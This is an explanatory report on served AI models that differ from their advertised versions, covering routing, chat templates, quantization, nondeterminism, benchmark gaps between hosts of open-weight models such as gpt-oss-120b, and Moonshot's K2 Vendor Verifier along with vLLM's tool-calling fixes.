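# Documented cases of served AI models differing from their advertised versions

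## What counts as a served model differing from its advertised version?

Most people who use a large language model, a program that continues text, reach it through a company's website, app, or API (application programming interface), which lets other software send a prompt and get a reply. The company states which model answers, and users take this on trust because they never see the machines that run it. Often the company did not make the model. Developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba publish the trained parameters, or weights, of many of their models, and any host with the hardware can then sell access to these open-weight models. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that 23 of the 29 hosts in its sample from late 2025 offered DeepSeek-V3/R1.

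The served model is everything that produces the answer a user receives: the weights, the numerical format they are stored in, the prompt formatting, the sampling, any hidden instructions, and the routing. The advertised version is the model and settings that the provider's model name, documentation or published prompt leads a user to expect. A divergence is any difference between the two, intended or not.

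Li and colleagues use a broader definition. They describe a hosted model as a "service object", S = (v, p, π, W, C, L, R, t), where v is the model variant, p the provider, π the protocol, W the amount of text the service accepts, C the price, L the speed, R the reliability and t the time of measurement. Price and speed do not change what the model writes, so they fall outside the served model as defined above. Time does belong in the definition, because an endpoint that ran the right model on Monday may not on Friday. Li and colleagues also separate claims about the exact released weights from claims about a named variant (such as an "instruct" or "thinking" release) and claims about a whole model family. For example, a catalogue entry reading "DeepSeek" supports only a claim about the family.

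### The path of a request

When a programmer asks a coding agent why a test fails, the question first goes to the harness, the software that manages the model's prompts, memory and tools. The harness combines the question with the earlier conversation, some files and a description of the tools the model may use, and it cuts or summarises whatever does not fit in the model's context window. If it cuts something the model needs, the model will seem forgetful even though its weights have not changed.

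The request then reaches a router, which looks up the requested model name and picks a model and a machine to run it on. For example, OpenAI's *Changelog* documents that requests for `gpt-5.6` go to `gpt-5.6-sol`. A reseller that passes requests on to other companies adds its own router in front of theirs, and the customer deals only with the reseller.

The provider usually puts a system prompt ahead of the user's message. It contains instructions on tone and forbidden topics, along with details such as today's date, and users mostly can't see it. Adding one sentence to it can change every answer on a subject. The undisclosed changes to Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, were made to its system prompt.

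A model reads a conversation as one long sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, with no separate slots for system, user and assistant. The chat template produces that sequence by placing a marker before the system's instructions and before each turn. It ends with the marker that opens the assistant's turn, so that the model continues with a reply. The developer trained the model on one particular layout. If a host misplaces a marker, the model receives text of a kind it rarely met in training, and its replies may be fluent but somewhat worse. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, singles out tool calling as fragile because models learn specific conventions for it, and a host that gets them slightly wrong causes unpredictable failures that are hard to diagnose.

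A host can also change a model's weights by quantizing them, which means rounding each weight to the nearest value that a smaller format can represent. A model with 70 billion weights fills 140 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits per weight and 70 gigabytes at 8 bits. The loss of quality varies a good deal. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored 78.2% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and its 8-bit copy scored 77.8%. On a set of mathematics problems, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 fell from 20.4% to 15.2% after quantization.

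From the weights and the token sequence the model computes a score z for every possible next token, and sampling turns the scores into a choice. The probability of token i is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where T is the temperature. With two candidates scored 2 and 1, the first has a probability of 73% at T = 1 and 88% at T = 0.5. At T = 0, by convention, the software always takes the top-scoring token, which engineers call greedy decoding. At any higher temperature the choice is a weighted random draw. Other settings restrict the draw, such as top-p, which discards the unlikely tail. Some APIs return log-probabilities with the text, that is, the logarithms of these probabilities (−0.31 for 73%). They can reveal a drift from 73% to 70% that the words alone would hide for a long time.

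A parser then separates the answer in the raw output from any reasoning and tool requests, and the output often goes through a safety filter too. In the programmer's case, the harness runs the tool, appends the result and sends everything through the same steps again. An agent may repeat this loop dozens of times on one task, so a small fault at any stage can cause problems many times.

### Which differences count

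Whether a difference counts as a divergence depends on what the provider promised, and providers promise less than a model's name may suggest. In *Model IDs and versioning*, Anthropic commits to not updating the weights or configuration behind an existing model ID. It reserves the right to change the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic, and warns that such updates occasionally cause "minor differences in observable behavior". Anthropic previously said that models with the same snapshot date were identical on all platforms and did not change. The current wording permits a slight shift after an infrastructure update, but it can't reasonably be read to cover a serving fault that makes answers plainly worse, so such a fault counts as a divergence even if the weights are intact. "Minor" has no numerical definition, so some cases will be unclear.

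CompactifAI advertises "highly-compressed versions" of open-weight models, so serving compressed weights does not count as a difference from the advertised version. But in the same press release, which Willison quotes, the company also claims that the models "retain original accuracy". When the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis ran OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b on a mathematics exam, CompactifAI's version scored 36.7%, while most hosts' versions scored 93.3%. That loss of accuracy does count as a difference, because it contradicts the company's claim.

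If a provider states that it sends requests to a smaller model when the larger one is overloaded, the advertised version is "the large model, or the small one under load". The provider breaks that promise if the small model also answers when the large one isn't overloaded, though a customer could hardly tell unless each reply were labelled with the model that wrote it. Cai and colleagues argue that if the provider hasn't documented the fallback, even benign rerouting for load breaks the implicit contract with the user.

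In the nearest real example, Google (2026) announced in its API changelog on October 8 that requests for `gemini-3.7-flash`, released on August 13, now go automatically to the newer `gemini-3.8-flash`. The name and the documentation now refer to different models. The sensible rule is that a specific public notice takes precedence over the name, so this is a disclosed change, not a divergence. This rule is lenient to providers. The changelog has no earlier entry warning of the switch, though Google may have warned customers elsewhere, and even with the notice, a researcher who compares `gemini-3.7-flash` scores from September and late October is comparing two different models.

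Sometimes the provider's notice is wrong. Google announced in February 2026 that it would shut down `gemini-3-pro-preview` on March 9. On that day, the name instead began pointing to `gemini-3.1-pro-preview`. Users who had read the February notice but not the new entry would have expected an error message, but they got answers from a different model.

Users are most likely to misjudge whether a served model differs from its advertised version when a new version appears under an unchanged name, because similar names can follow different rules. The alias `gemini-flash-latest` moved to Gemini 3 Flash Preview in January 2026 and to Gemini 3.5 Flash in May. A "latest" alias is meant to move, so leaving the old model in place would have been the divergence. Anthropic's `claude-sonnet-4-5` is also an alias that follows the most recent snapshot, but `claude-sonnet-4-6` is a fixed snapshot. Anthropic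 calls the belief that the newer names move "a common misconception". Silently replacing the model behind `claude-sonnet-4-6` would therefore be a clear divergence, though it would be normal for `claude-sonnet-4-5`.

According to a 2025 copy of Google's *Gemini models*, `gemini-2.0-flash` pointed to the newest stable release and `gemini-2.0-flash-001` to a specific one. But Google Cloud's *model versions* lists `gemini-2.5-pro` as both the moving alias and the stable version it points to, so a customer cannot tell from the name alone which promise applies. Google said only that specific stable models "usually don't change". It promised no stability for experimental models and said it could swap one for another without notice, so an unannounced swap there is not a divergence.

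A default changed with notice is the easiest case to classify. On May 6, 2026, Google announced that one of its APIs would use a new response layout by default from May 26, and that it would remove the old layout on June 8. Customers had 20 days' notice, and the advertised version changed on the date given. But software that still reads the old field will get no data from it, and its users may well conclude that the model has broken.

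### Two honest runs that disagree

A screenshot of one bad answer to a familiar question is weak evidence that the provider has swapped the model, because at any temperature above zero each token is a random draw, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) and textbooks describe. Suppose the right model errs on a question in 10% of tries and a degraded one in 20%. A single error then doubles the odds that the degraded model is being served, so odds of 1 to 100 would rise only to 1 to 50.

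Setting the temperature to 0 ought to remove the element of chance. It does not. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, compared answers that one model gave to one question with greedy decoding under different hardware and batch settings. The texts ran identically up to a certain token, where the model assigned these probabilities:

| Next token | First run | Second run |
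|---|---|---|
| "know" | 49.75% | 46.64% |
| "have" | 43.91% | 46.65% |
| "need" | 3.18% | 3.39% |

Two runs can produce different text even when nobody has substituted the model. Here the first run continues with "know", and the second continues with "have" because it is more probable by a hundredth of a percentage point. From there, each run builds on a different sentence.

The shift comes from rounding. Computers store these numbers with a fixed number of digits, so the order in which they are added affects the result. With three significant digits, 1000 + 4 gives 1004, which rounds to 1000, and adding another 4 gives 1000 again. Adding the two fours first gives a total of 1008, which rounds to 1010. A model performs a vast number of additions per token, and a tiny discrepancy can change which token it picks when two candidates are nearly tied.

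Published explanations differ on why the order of additions varies between runs. Yuan and colleagues attribute it to the scheduling of parallel threads on a graphics chip (GPU). Horace He's essay *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) rejects this explanation for ordinary text generation, because repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same GPU gave bit-for-bit identical results. The essay attributes the variation to batching. A server processes several users' requests together, and the GPU routines split up their sums differently depending on how many requests there are, so one customer's answer can depend on how busy the server is. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) agrees and adds that fixing the random seed does not help, because the seed controls the random draw and not the arithmetic.

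Horace He's experiment at Thinking Machines Lab is good evidence for the batching explanation. The lab gave a large Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the lab rewrote the routines to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 outputs were identical throughout. The rewritten routines are slower (42 seconds against 26 in a test on a smaller model), which gives hosts a reason to accept the variation.

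Hardware and batch size can also change benchmark scores. Yuan and colleagues ran a small reasoning model on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, under 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. The standard deviation of its accuracy was about 9 percentage points with 16-bit arithmetic in the common BF16 format, and zero with 32-bit arithmetic. On MATH500, a larger set of problems, the 16-bit figure was about 1 point. A gap of several points between two hosts therefore deserves attention on a long exam, but these settings alone could explain it on a short one.

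Detection is still possible because this noise can be measured. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran four models on several GPUs and measured how much token probabilities changed when a prompt was batched with different prompts. The changes were of similar size in all four models. They were significant for probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 and much smaller near 0 or 1. Two honest hosts should therefore nearly always agree where a model is almost certain of the next token, and a disagreement there is far stronger evidence of a real difference than one between nearly tied tokens like "know" and "have". However, an auditor cannot require identical text. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts at temperature 0 to several API services and to their own copies of the same two models, and the outputs never matched exactly.

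### Access, and something to compare with

People who suspect a divergence can see very different amounts of the system. With text access, they can send prompts and read replies, like any user of a chat app. Metadata access adds the structured fields of an API response: the model name, the reason the text ended, token counts, and sometimes log-probabilities. Client access covers the software and session logs on the user's own machine, where a programmer can check what the harness sent. Internal access covers the provider's prompts, code, weights, configuration and deployment records, and normally only the provider's staff have it. Having one of these kinds of access doesn't guarantee having everything in the kinds listed before it. For example, a programmer with full session logs may be using an API that returns no log-probabilities.

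Metadata also varies in its value as evidence. The provider's software fills in the model name in a response, so the name only restates the provider's claim about which model it is serving. Log-probabilities are much stronger evidence because they come from the model's computation, but many providers withhold them. When Cai and colleagues surveyed 11 providers in March 2025, OpenAI and DeepSeek returned log-probabilities for the top 20 candidate tokens, five others returned them for between one and five tokens, and Anthropic, Mistral, Amazon Bedrock and Nebius returned none.

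How much an auditor can see of a served model doesn't determine whether they have a trusted reference to compare it with. A trusted reference is a version known to be right, either the developer's own API or a copy of the weights that the auditor runs. If the model is open-weight, an auditor who has only text access to a host can still download the weights and build an excellent reference. An outsider auditing a closed model has no independent copy to compare it with, even if the API returns 20 log-probabilities per token. Saved replies from last month are a weaker substitute, since they can show that the service has changed but not which version was the advertised one.

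References are also imperfect. Cai and colleagues found small differences in log-probabilities when they ran the same weights on different GPUs and serving software, so an auditor has to learn how much unmodified copies differ before accusing a host of changing the model. The reference may be underspecified as well. Willison observes that developers tend to release open weights with loose instructions for running them on a single platform, which leaves hosts to work out the rest.

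### From suspicion to cause

Noticing a change, proving it and finding its cause are separate tasks that may each require different access. Users can notice a change with only text access and some familiarity with the model, but this produces many false alarms. Proving a divergence requires repeated measurements, a trusted reference and an estimate of the ordinary noise. The cause is usually in code or configuration that outsiders cannot read. Client-side faults are the main exception, because users have the logs. In one case, Artificial Analysis measured a low score for Microsoft Azure's copy of gpt-oss-120b. Willison reports that a Microsoft employee then explained that old serving software had ignored the customer's "reasoning effort" setting and run every request at medium. An outsider who had only the score could just as plausibly have blamed quantization.

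A divergence is confirmed when the provider admits it, measured when an outside test shows it, and alleged when only users report it. Confirmation is the best available evidence of a cause, but the provider has an interest in how the story sounds, and outsiders can rarely check the details. A careful measurement can be stronger evidence that a difference exists, but it typically doesn't show why. These three grades therefore apply to individual claims rather than whole cases. Azure's fault was both measured and confirmed. Amazon's copy of the same model also scored below most others in that test, but Amazon had given no explanation when Willison wrote, so the shortfall was measured and any account of its cause was a guess.

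## How much do different hosts of the same open-weight model vary?

Several companies began selling access to gpt-oss-120b the day OpenAI released it in August 2025. Artificial Analysis (2025) put their median price at $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.69 per million output tokens. Most of these hosts offered the same published weights, so a customer might have expected the same answers from each and chosen by price or speed.

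The firm tested that expectation with the 30 mathematics problems of the 2025 AIME. It ran the exam 32 times on each host, with the model's reasoning effort (how long it works before answering) set to "high". According to Willison, the median score was 28 problems out of 30 (93.3%) at Cerebras, Nebius, Fireworks, DeepInfra, Novita and Together AI. It was 27 at Parasail, 26 at Groq, 25 at Amazon, 24 at Azure, and 11 at CompactifAI, which served a compressed version of the model.

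Chance can't explain the larger gaps, such as Azure's 13.3-point shortfall from the leaders. Even if single runs at one host varied as much as those of the small model in Yuan and colleagues' hardware experiments, which had a standard deviation of about 9 points, the average of 32 runs would have a standard error of only 9/√32 = 1.6 points, and the median's would be slightly larger. Parasail's shortfall of 3.3 points, equivalent to one problem, is weak evidence of a real difference.

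Only Azure's shortfall has a confirmed cause. Microsoft's catalogue page for the model, *gpt oss 120b*, lets customers choose low, medium or high reasoning effort. Lucas Pickup of Microsoft said that an old version of vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program, had overridden this choice with "medium". The requests still succeeded, so a customer who had asked for high effort had no obvious sign that anything was wrong. Microsoft then fixed the fault on all its servers for the model, and Azure's median rose to 93.3% in the August 20 results. The rise is good evidence that Pickup's explanation was right and that the ignored setting had caused the whole gap, about four problems in 30.

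Groq also rose to 93.3%. Willison attributed the changes in the new chart to fixes by the vendors, but he did not say what Groq fixed. Amazon fell from 83.3% to 80.0%, and Google's Vertex service, new to the chart, scored 83.3%. He had no explanation for either result. CompactifAI no longer appeared in the chart.

### A broader test in 2026

AIME tests one kind of reasoning with short final answers, so a host can do well on it and still mishandle tools or long documents. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced an Endpoint Accuracy Index that covers reasoning, tool use and long documents. The firm compares each endpoint, meaning one host's offering of one model, with a reference copy of the official weights that it runs itself at the precision the developer recommends.

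As Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.0 Methodology* sets out, the index combines 500 tool-calling tasks, run three times, with 250 questions from the very hard Humanity's Last Exam and 25 questions about documents totalling some 100,000 tokens, each run ten times. For each test the firm divides the endpoint's accuracy by the reference's, and it then averages the three ratios:

index = (1/3) × Σ (endpoint accuracy / reference accuracy)

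For gpt-oss-120b, the reference scored 37% on tool calling and some endpoints scored 22%, a ratio of 0.59. An endpoint that scored 22% but matched the reference on the other two tests would get an index of 86%.

The table lists the index and the AIME medians for eight hosts. The October figures come from the Japanese edition of the firm's results page, *gpt-oss-120b (High) APIプロバイダーのベンチマークと分析*, and the November figures come from the English edition, *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis*.

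| Host | AIME median, August 20, 2025 | Index, October 2026 | Index, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 80.0% | 101% | 104% |
| Nebius | 93.3% | 97% | 102% |
| Parasail | 90.0% | 98% | 97% |
| Azure | 93.3% | 93% | 97% |
| Cerebras | 93.3% | 87% | 92% |
| Groq | 93.3% | 86% | 90% |
| Together AI | 93.3% | 77% | 81% |
| Google Vertex | 83.3% | 72% | 78% |

The AIME figures are raw scores and the index is relative to a reference, so only the hosts' rankings can be compared. Together AI fell from joint first on AIME to second last on the index, while Amazon rose from last to first. Amazon may have fixed something during the year, or the cause of its low AIME score may not affect the newer tests, but the scores are not enough to tell which.

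Of the 12 hosts with one score in each edition, 11 scored higher in November than in October. The more plausible cause is the firm's move from version 1.0 of the index to version 1.1 between the two editions, since so many companies are unlikely to have improved their service in the same month. Someone who tracked only Google Vertex, which rose from 72% to 78%, might well have concluded that Google had fixed a problem.

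Artificial Analysis also reports that hosts of gpt-oss-120b parse and format tool calls differently, that some endpoints generate far fewer reasoning tokens at the same effort setting, and that some have context windows too small for the long documents. Some hosts of GLM-5.2, another open-weight model, limit output length so tightly that they cut the model off before it finishes reasoning. The most restrictive endpoints scored half the reference's result or less on the hard questions. Most endpoints for DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the reference, so the size of the problem depends on the model as well as the host.

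### Price as a guide to accuracy

Two studies from 2026 looked at many models at once. Li and colleagues' May study used requests from the last quarter of 2025 and measured many aspects of each service, but not the quality of its answers. For popular models, most hosts' list prices were within 5% of the official price. Speed, context length and error handling varied much more. The share of requests that got slow responses ranged from under 0.3% at some hosts to nearly 5% at others, though the study does not publish its threshold for "slow". The data come from AI Ping, a routing service that employs several of the authors, who declare the conflict of interest.

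*You Cannot Pick a Provider from the Price List* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured the accuracy of hosts' answers. The researchers sent each request to a specific host through a public aggregator, a reseller that gives access to many hosts, with automatic switching turned off. They began with short tests of classification, extraction and mathematics on six models, then ran 150 questions each from GSM8K (school mathematics) and MMLU, and 100 programming problems from HumanEval. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy they found among the hosts of each model.

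| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94–96% | 85–91% | 91–92% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 93–95% | 78–80% | 84–85% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76–85% | 64–68% | 59–70% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56–96% | 78–84% | 63–84% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 95–97% | 77–84% | 85–89% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 96–97% | 80–81% | not reported |

Most of these ranges are narrow. He et al. report a clear separation between hosts in only two of the 17 combinations of model and benchmark, both for Llama 3.3 70B and both because of Cloudflare. On GSM8K, Cloudflare's copy answered 84 of 150 questions correctly (56%), while DeepInfra's answered 144 (96%). Sampling noise can't plausibly explain a gap that large. DeepInfra was also the cheapest of the 11 hosts, at $0.21 per million tokens compared with Cloudflare's $1.27.

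Prices for the same model differed by a factor of up to 8.8, with the largest difference for Llama 3.1 8B. Li and colleagues found uniform prices, which may be partly because the two studies cover different sets of models. Much of the demand in the AI Ping data is for DeepSeek and Qwen models, whose developers sell access themselves and so set a price for other hosts to follow. In the aggregator data, prices for DeepSeek-V3.1 differed by a factor of only 2.3. But prices for Llama 4 Maverick, which is not a DeepSeek or Qwen model, differed by a factor of only 2.0, so the developers' own prices can be only part of the explanation.

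He and colleagues found no statistically significant correlation between a host's price and its accuracy. They ranked the hosts of each model on both measures and computed the correlation between the rankings, which can range from −1 to +1. The median over 21 combinations of model and task was +0.05 with the latest measurements and −0.22 with the earliest. More expensive hosts did tend to be faster. The median correlation between price and response time was −0.61, and the correlation was negative in all 21 combinations. In the short tests, the cheapest host scored more than five points below the best one in 5 of 18 combinations, and the most expensive host did so in 3.

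Two endpoints from the same company, DeepInfra, scored differently in the October results for gpt-oss-120b. The more expensive one scored 84% of the reference, and the cheaper one scored 97%.

He and colleagues repeated their measurements 13 and 43 days after the first round, each time looking for the cheapest host that was accurate and available. Their choice changed in six cases. Only one change followed a drop in accuracy, which was DeepInfra's on extraction with Llama 3.3 70B. The others came from hosts becoming available or unavailable, limiting requests or leaving the market. In a separate trial of 12 hosts over 36 hours of continuous use, no host's accuracy collapsed. Sudden losses of quality seem to be uncommon, but these data are too limited to establish how uncommon.

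### From a low score to a degraded model

A host can score badly because the tester asked too few questions, even if its model is no worse. With 150 questions and an accuracy near 80%, the 95% margin of error is about 6 points either way for one host's score and about 9 points for the difference between two hosts. He et al. compared the cheapest and best hosts in 17 combinations and could show statistically that they were within five points of each other in only 4. Most of the remaining cases are undecided. In their live trial, an automatic rule that judged hosts on very small samples wrongly suspended some of them on the programming problems, so the researchers had to require more evidence before a suspension.

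Apparent differences can also come from the testing software. In an early run, He and colleagues set the output token limit too low, which cut off a strong model's reasoning and made it look severely degraded. They corrected this before the reported experiments, but a customer who made the same mistake would probably have blamed the host.

Hosts can also add their own settings. Parasail's documentation page *GPT-OSS 20b and 120b* describes a "thinking budget" that caps reasoning tokens separately from the effort setting. A comparison of hosts at "high" effort can therefore include both capped and uncapped models. Because Parasail documents the cap, any resulting loss of accuracy does not count as a divergence from the advertised model.

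Failed requests should be counted separately from wrong answers. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis reported that 31.6% of its test requests to DeepInfra's gpt-oss-120b endpoint ended in an error, a rate limit or a timeout, yet the endpoint's accuracy was 98% of the reference. If Artificial Analysis had marked every failure as a wrong answer, an overloaded service would have looked like a damaged model. Li and colleagues also found hosts whose failed requests returned an empty reply with the status code for success, which simple testing software would mark as a wrong answer.

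Repeated runs, a generous output limit and separate counts of failures deal with most of these problems. With those precautions, a public benchmark and access to the model's text output are enough to show that one host does worse than another on a given task on a given day. Finding the cause is much harder because different faults can produce the same wrong answers. Cloudflare's copy of Llama 3.3 70B scored close to the other hosts on MMLU, which needs only short answers, but far below them on mathematics and code, which need longer outputs. An undisclosed limit on output length could explain this, as could a numerical error that builds up over a long answer or a badly formatted prompt that matters more on some tasks than others. He and colleagues do not say whether quantization, software bugs, sampling settings or interference from the aggregator was responsible, and their data could not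 show which.

Token counts help somewhat to identify the cause of a low score. On Artificial Analysis' tests, the lowest-scoring endpoints produced roughly half as many output tokens as the reference, which suggests cut-off answers or reduced effort more than altered weights. A customer could have caught a fault like Azure's by sending the same problems at medium and high effort and comparing reply lengths. This relies on the host to count tokens correctly. In a forum post titled *Why are reasoning_tokens for openai/gpt-oss-120b-maas always returned as 0?*, a user of Google's copy reports the zero count even though the response in the post contains reasoning.

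A single reply is occasionally enough to show what kind of fault a host has. In a post on NVIDIA's developer forum, one user alleged that a control token appeared as text in answers from NVIDIA's copy of gpt-oss-120b. The token marks the end of the model's reply and is normally hidden. If the allegation is accurate, the fault is in how the host processes the output, and it is visible without a benchmark.

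### Does declared precision predict quality?

Some hosts state the numerical format in which they run a model. BF16 uses 16 bits per number, FP8 uses 8, and FP4 and its variants MXFP4 and NVFP4 use about 4. Artificial Analysis's comparison of GLM-5.2 hosts lists endpoints such as "DeepInfra (FP4)" and "GMI (FP8)". DeepInfra's FP4 endpoint was the cheapest, at $0.37 per million tokens, and Nebius's FP4 endpoint was the fastest in another edition of the page. Customers may reasonably suspect that these cheaper or faster endpoints give worse answers.

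Quantization can reduce accuracy, as the mathematics scores of the small Llama 3 model showed. But a label such as "4-bit" doesn't always mean that the host has reduced the model's precision. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b with most of its weights in MXFP4, a 4-bit format, so a host that serves it in 4 bits is serving the original. The official GLM-5.2 weights that Artificial Analysis uses as its reference are in FP8, so an FP4 copy of that model has lost precision, but an FP8 copy may not have.

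Even for a single model, declared precision does not explain most of the variation between hosts. He et al. report that two endpoints with the same declared precision can differ sharply in accuracy. All hosts of gpt-oss-120b start from the same 4-bit weights, yet their scores ranged from 72% to 101% of the reference in October 2026. Some hosts may have converted the weights again for their own hardware, but the causes Artificial Analysis observed for this model were tool-call handling, shorter reasoning and restricted context. A customer choosing between an FP4 and an FP8 endpoint would learn more from testing both on their own task than from the labels.

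None of these studies reports a host that misstated its precision, but their methods were very unlikely to detect one. The 8-bit copy of the large Llama 3 model that Cai and colleagues tested lost only 0.4 points on MMLU. Reliably detecting a drop that small between two independent samples would take roughly 170,000 answers from each host, and MMLU has only about 14,000 test questions. A host could advertise BF16, serve 8-bit weights and still pass any ordinary benchmark. Checking its claim would require the host's deployment records or a test far more sensitive than benchmark accuracy.

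## What do vendor verification tools measure, and what faults did they expose?

Developers that publish a model's weights often sell access to the model too, so they can send a fixed set of requests to both their own service and other hosts and compare the results. In 2025, Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the open-weight Kimi K2 models, built the K2 Vendor Verifier to make this comparison for tool calls, the structured messages a model outputs to make other software perform actions such as running a search or editing a file. Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) explains that the company built the tool because K2 performed inconsistently across hosts, and customers could compare cost and speed but had no easy way to check quality.

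Moonshot also had a commercial interest. It competes with the hosts it tests, and it used the same announcement to promote its own API as much better at tool calling. But the verifier is open source, so a host that disputes its score can repeat the test.

### Replaying recorded requests

The full test has 4,000 requests. EvalScope, an evaluation toolkit, distributes a 2,000-request version for the K2 Thinking model, which it documents on its *K2-Vendor-Verifier* page. Each request contains a conversation, a list of available tools and a record of what the official API did. In the sample request on that page, a user chats about screenshots and poetry with an assistant that can search the web and fetch pages. The official API answered in text and used neither tool. If a host's copy of the model runs a search at that point, the verifier counts a disagreement.

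This takes metadata access, because the tester reads the finish reason and the tool-call fields of each response. The verifier counts the requests on which both services called a tool (true positives, TP), those on which only the host did (false positives, FP) and those on which only the official API did (false negatives, FN). It then computes

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

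F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is low if either precision or recall is low. In one run, the official API called tools on 1,286 of the 4,000 requests, or 32%. A host that called a tool every time would have a recall of 100% and a precision of 32%, which gives an F1 of 49%. The official API doesn't always make the best choice, though, and a host loses points for differing from it even when the host's copy of the model made a more sensible one.

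The verifier also checks each call against the tool's schema, which declares the tool's arguments and their types. The search tool in the sample request requires a list of strings named `queries`, so a call that supplies a single string fails. The check doesn't cover the quality of the queries, so a list of useless ones passes.

According to EvalScope, Moonshot's instructions give an F1 of 0.73 as the rough pass mark. One good reason to set it well below 1 is that even two runs of the official API wouldn't match perfectly. Moonshot runs K2 Thinking at a temperature of 1, so whether the model calls a tool on a borderline request is partly random. Suppose it always calls a tool on 1,000 requests and does so half the time on another 600. Two runs would each make about 1,300 calls but would have only about 1,150 in common (the 1,000 certain ones and a quarter of the 600), for an F1 of 0.88. With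 more borderline requests, the F1 would be lower. EvalScope doesn't explain why the pass mark is 0.73 and not, say, 0.78, so narrowly missing it is weak evidence against a host.

Moonshot has also published a different score for named hosts of its K2-0905 model, which measures how similar each host was to the official API. SourcePulse's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, a summary of Moonshot's code repository, lists the scores but gives no test dates. Moonshot's own faster "Turbo" service scored 99.26%, Novita 92.87%, Groq 89.39%, Fireworks 88.83%, Nebius 70.49%, Chutes 49.12% and AtlasCloud 48.93%. Nebius had tied for first place on the gpt-oss-120b mathematics exam, so a host that runs one model well can still have trouble with another.

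The similarity score is cruder than F1 because it compares totals, such as how many replies ended in a tool call and how many calls failed the schema check. A host could make 1,286 valid calls, all on requests where the official API made none, and its totals would look almost perfect even though its F1 would be zero.

### From 218 valid calls to about 1,000

A low score doesn't show what caused it. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how an engineer found the causes of a low score for K2-0905. The engineer was running the published weights on version 0.11.0 of the vLLM serving program and expected results close to the official API's.

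| | Official API | First vLLM run | vLLM after repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 1,286 | 248 | 1,325 |
| Calls that failed the schema check | 0 | 30 | 318 |
| Valid calls | 1,286 | 218 | 1,007 |

The first run produced 17% as many valid tool calls as the official API. Most of its replies ended as text instead of a tool call. Even if the official API had called a tool on all 248 requests where the first run did, the F1 would have been only about 32%.

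The biggest fault was in the chat template. K2's template adds the marker that opens the assistant's turn only if the serving program passes a setting called `add_generation_prompt`. Moonshot's code accepted this setting through a catch-all for extra arguments. For security reasons, vLLM passes only arguments that a function explicitly names, so it dropped the setting without an error. The prompt then ended after the user's message, and the model continued that message instead of replying to it.

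The engineer found this by manually building the full prompt with Moonshot's code and sending it to a lower-level vLLM endpoint that accepts raw text. Most of the failures disappeared, which showed that the fault was in vLLM's handling of the template, not in the weights. A customer of a commercial host usually can't repeat this experiment, because the host builds the prompt on its own servers and many hosts offer only a chat endpoint.

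The second fault affected conversations in which the assistant had already called a tool without writing any text. vLLM converted the empty message in the history from an empty string into a list with one empty text item. The template was written for a string, so it inserted the list's programming notation, `[{'type': 'text', 'text': ''}]`, into the conversation as if the assistant had written it.

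The third fault was in the parser that extracts tool calls from the output. K2 labels its calls in the form `functions.search:2`. If an earlier call in the conversation came from another system and had a label like `search:0`, the model sometimes copied that format and wrote `search:2`. The parser found the tool's name by splitting the label at the full stop, so a label without one caused an error, and vLLM discarded a usable call. Correct prompts made these labels rarer, so fixing the first two faults also made this error less frequent.

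Moonshot fixed the first two by changing files it publishes with the weights. A host that downloaded the official release before these fixes and ran it on unmodified vLLM could have failed the verifier badly without altering the model or cutting costs. The engineer also proposed changing vLLM to accept the hidden setting and tolerate unusual labels.

After the repairs the precision was 81.96% and the recall 85.24%, so

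F1 = 2 × 0.8196 × 0.8524 / (0.8196 + 0.8524) = 0.8357

or 83.57%. These percentages imply that both services called a tool on about 1,086 requests, vLLM alone on about 239 and the official API alone on about 188. They disagreed on roughly 11% of requests, and some of that is probably the ordinary randomness of sampling.

The post's table gives 1,007 valid calls and 318 schema errors after the repairs, but its text gives 971 and 316. The totals differ (1,325 and 1,287), so the figures may come from separate runs. Either way, about a quarter of the calls were still invalid. A host with these results could pass a threshold based on F1 alone, since F1 measures only the decision to call a tool.

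### The software behind the official API

Many of the remaining errors were calls to tools that the request did not offer. For example, if the history showed that an image generator had been available earlier, the model might still call it. The official API did not produce these errors because Moonshot runs a component called the Enforcer, which constrains decoding. At each step of a tool call, it rules out any token that would lead to a forbidden output, so the model can name only the tools in the request. vLLM had no equivalent, though Moonshot was working with its developers to add one.

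The official API also renames every old call label to the standard form before the model reads the conversation, so Moonshot's own customers never ran into the third fault. The verifier therefore compares hosts with the weights plus software that Moonshot had not released with them. A host could serve the exact weights with a correct template and still have a schema error rate well above zero, so a high rate is poor evidence that a host has changed the model. Customers still have reason to care about these errors, because an agent that calls a nonexistent tool gets nothing back.

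Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026) avoids this problem because the firm runs its own reference copies on vLLM or SGLang, a similar program, so no host loses points for lacking a developer's private software. But the reference copies share any faults in the public software. If the firm had used the unrepaired vLLM set-up for K2, its reference copy would also have missed most tool calls, and hosts with the same fault would have appeared to match it.

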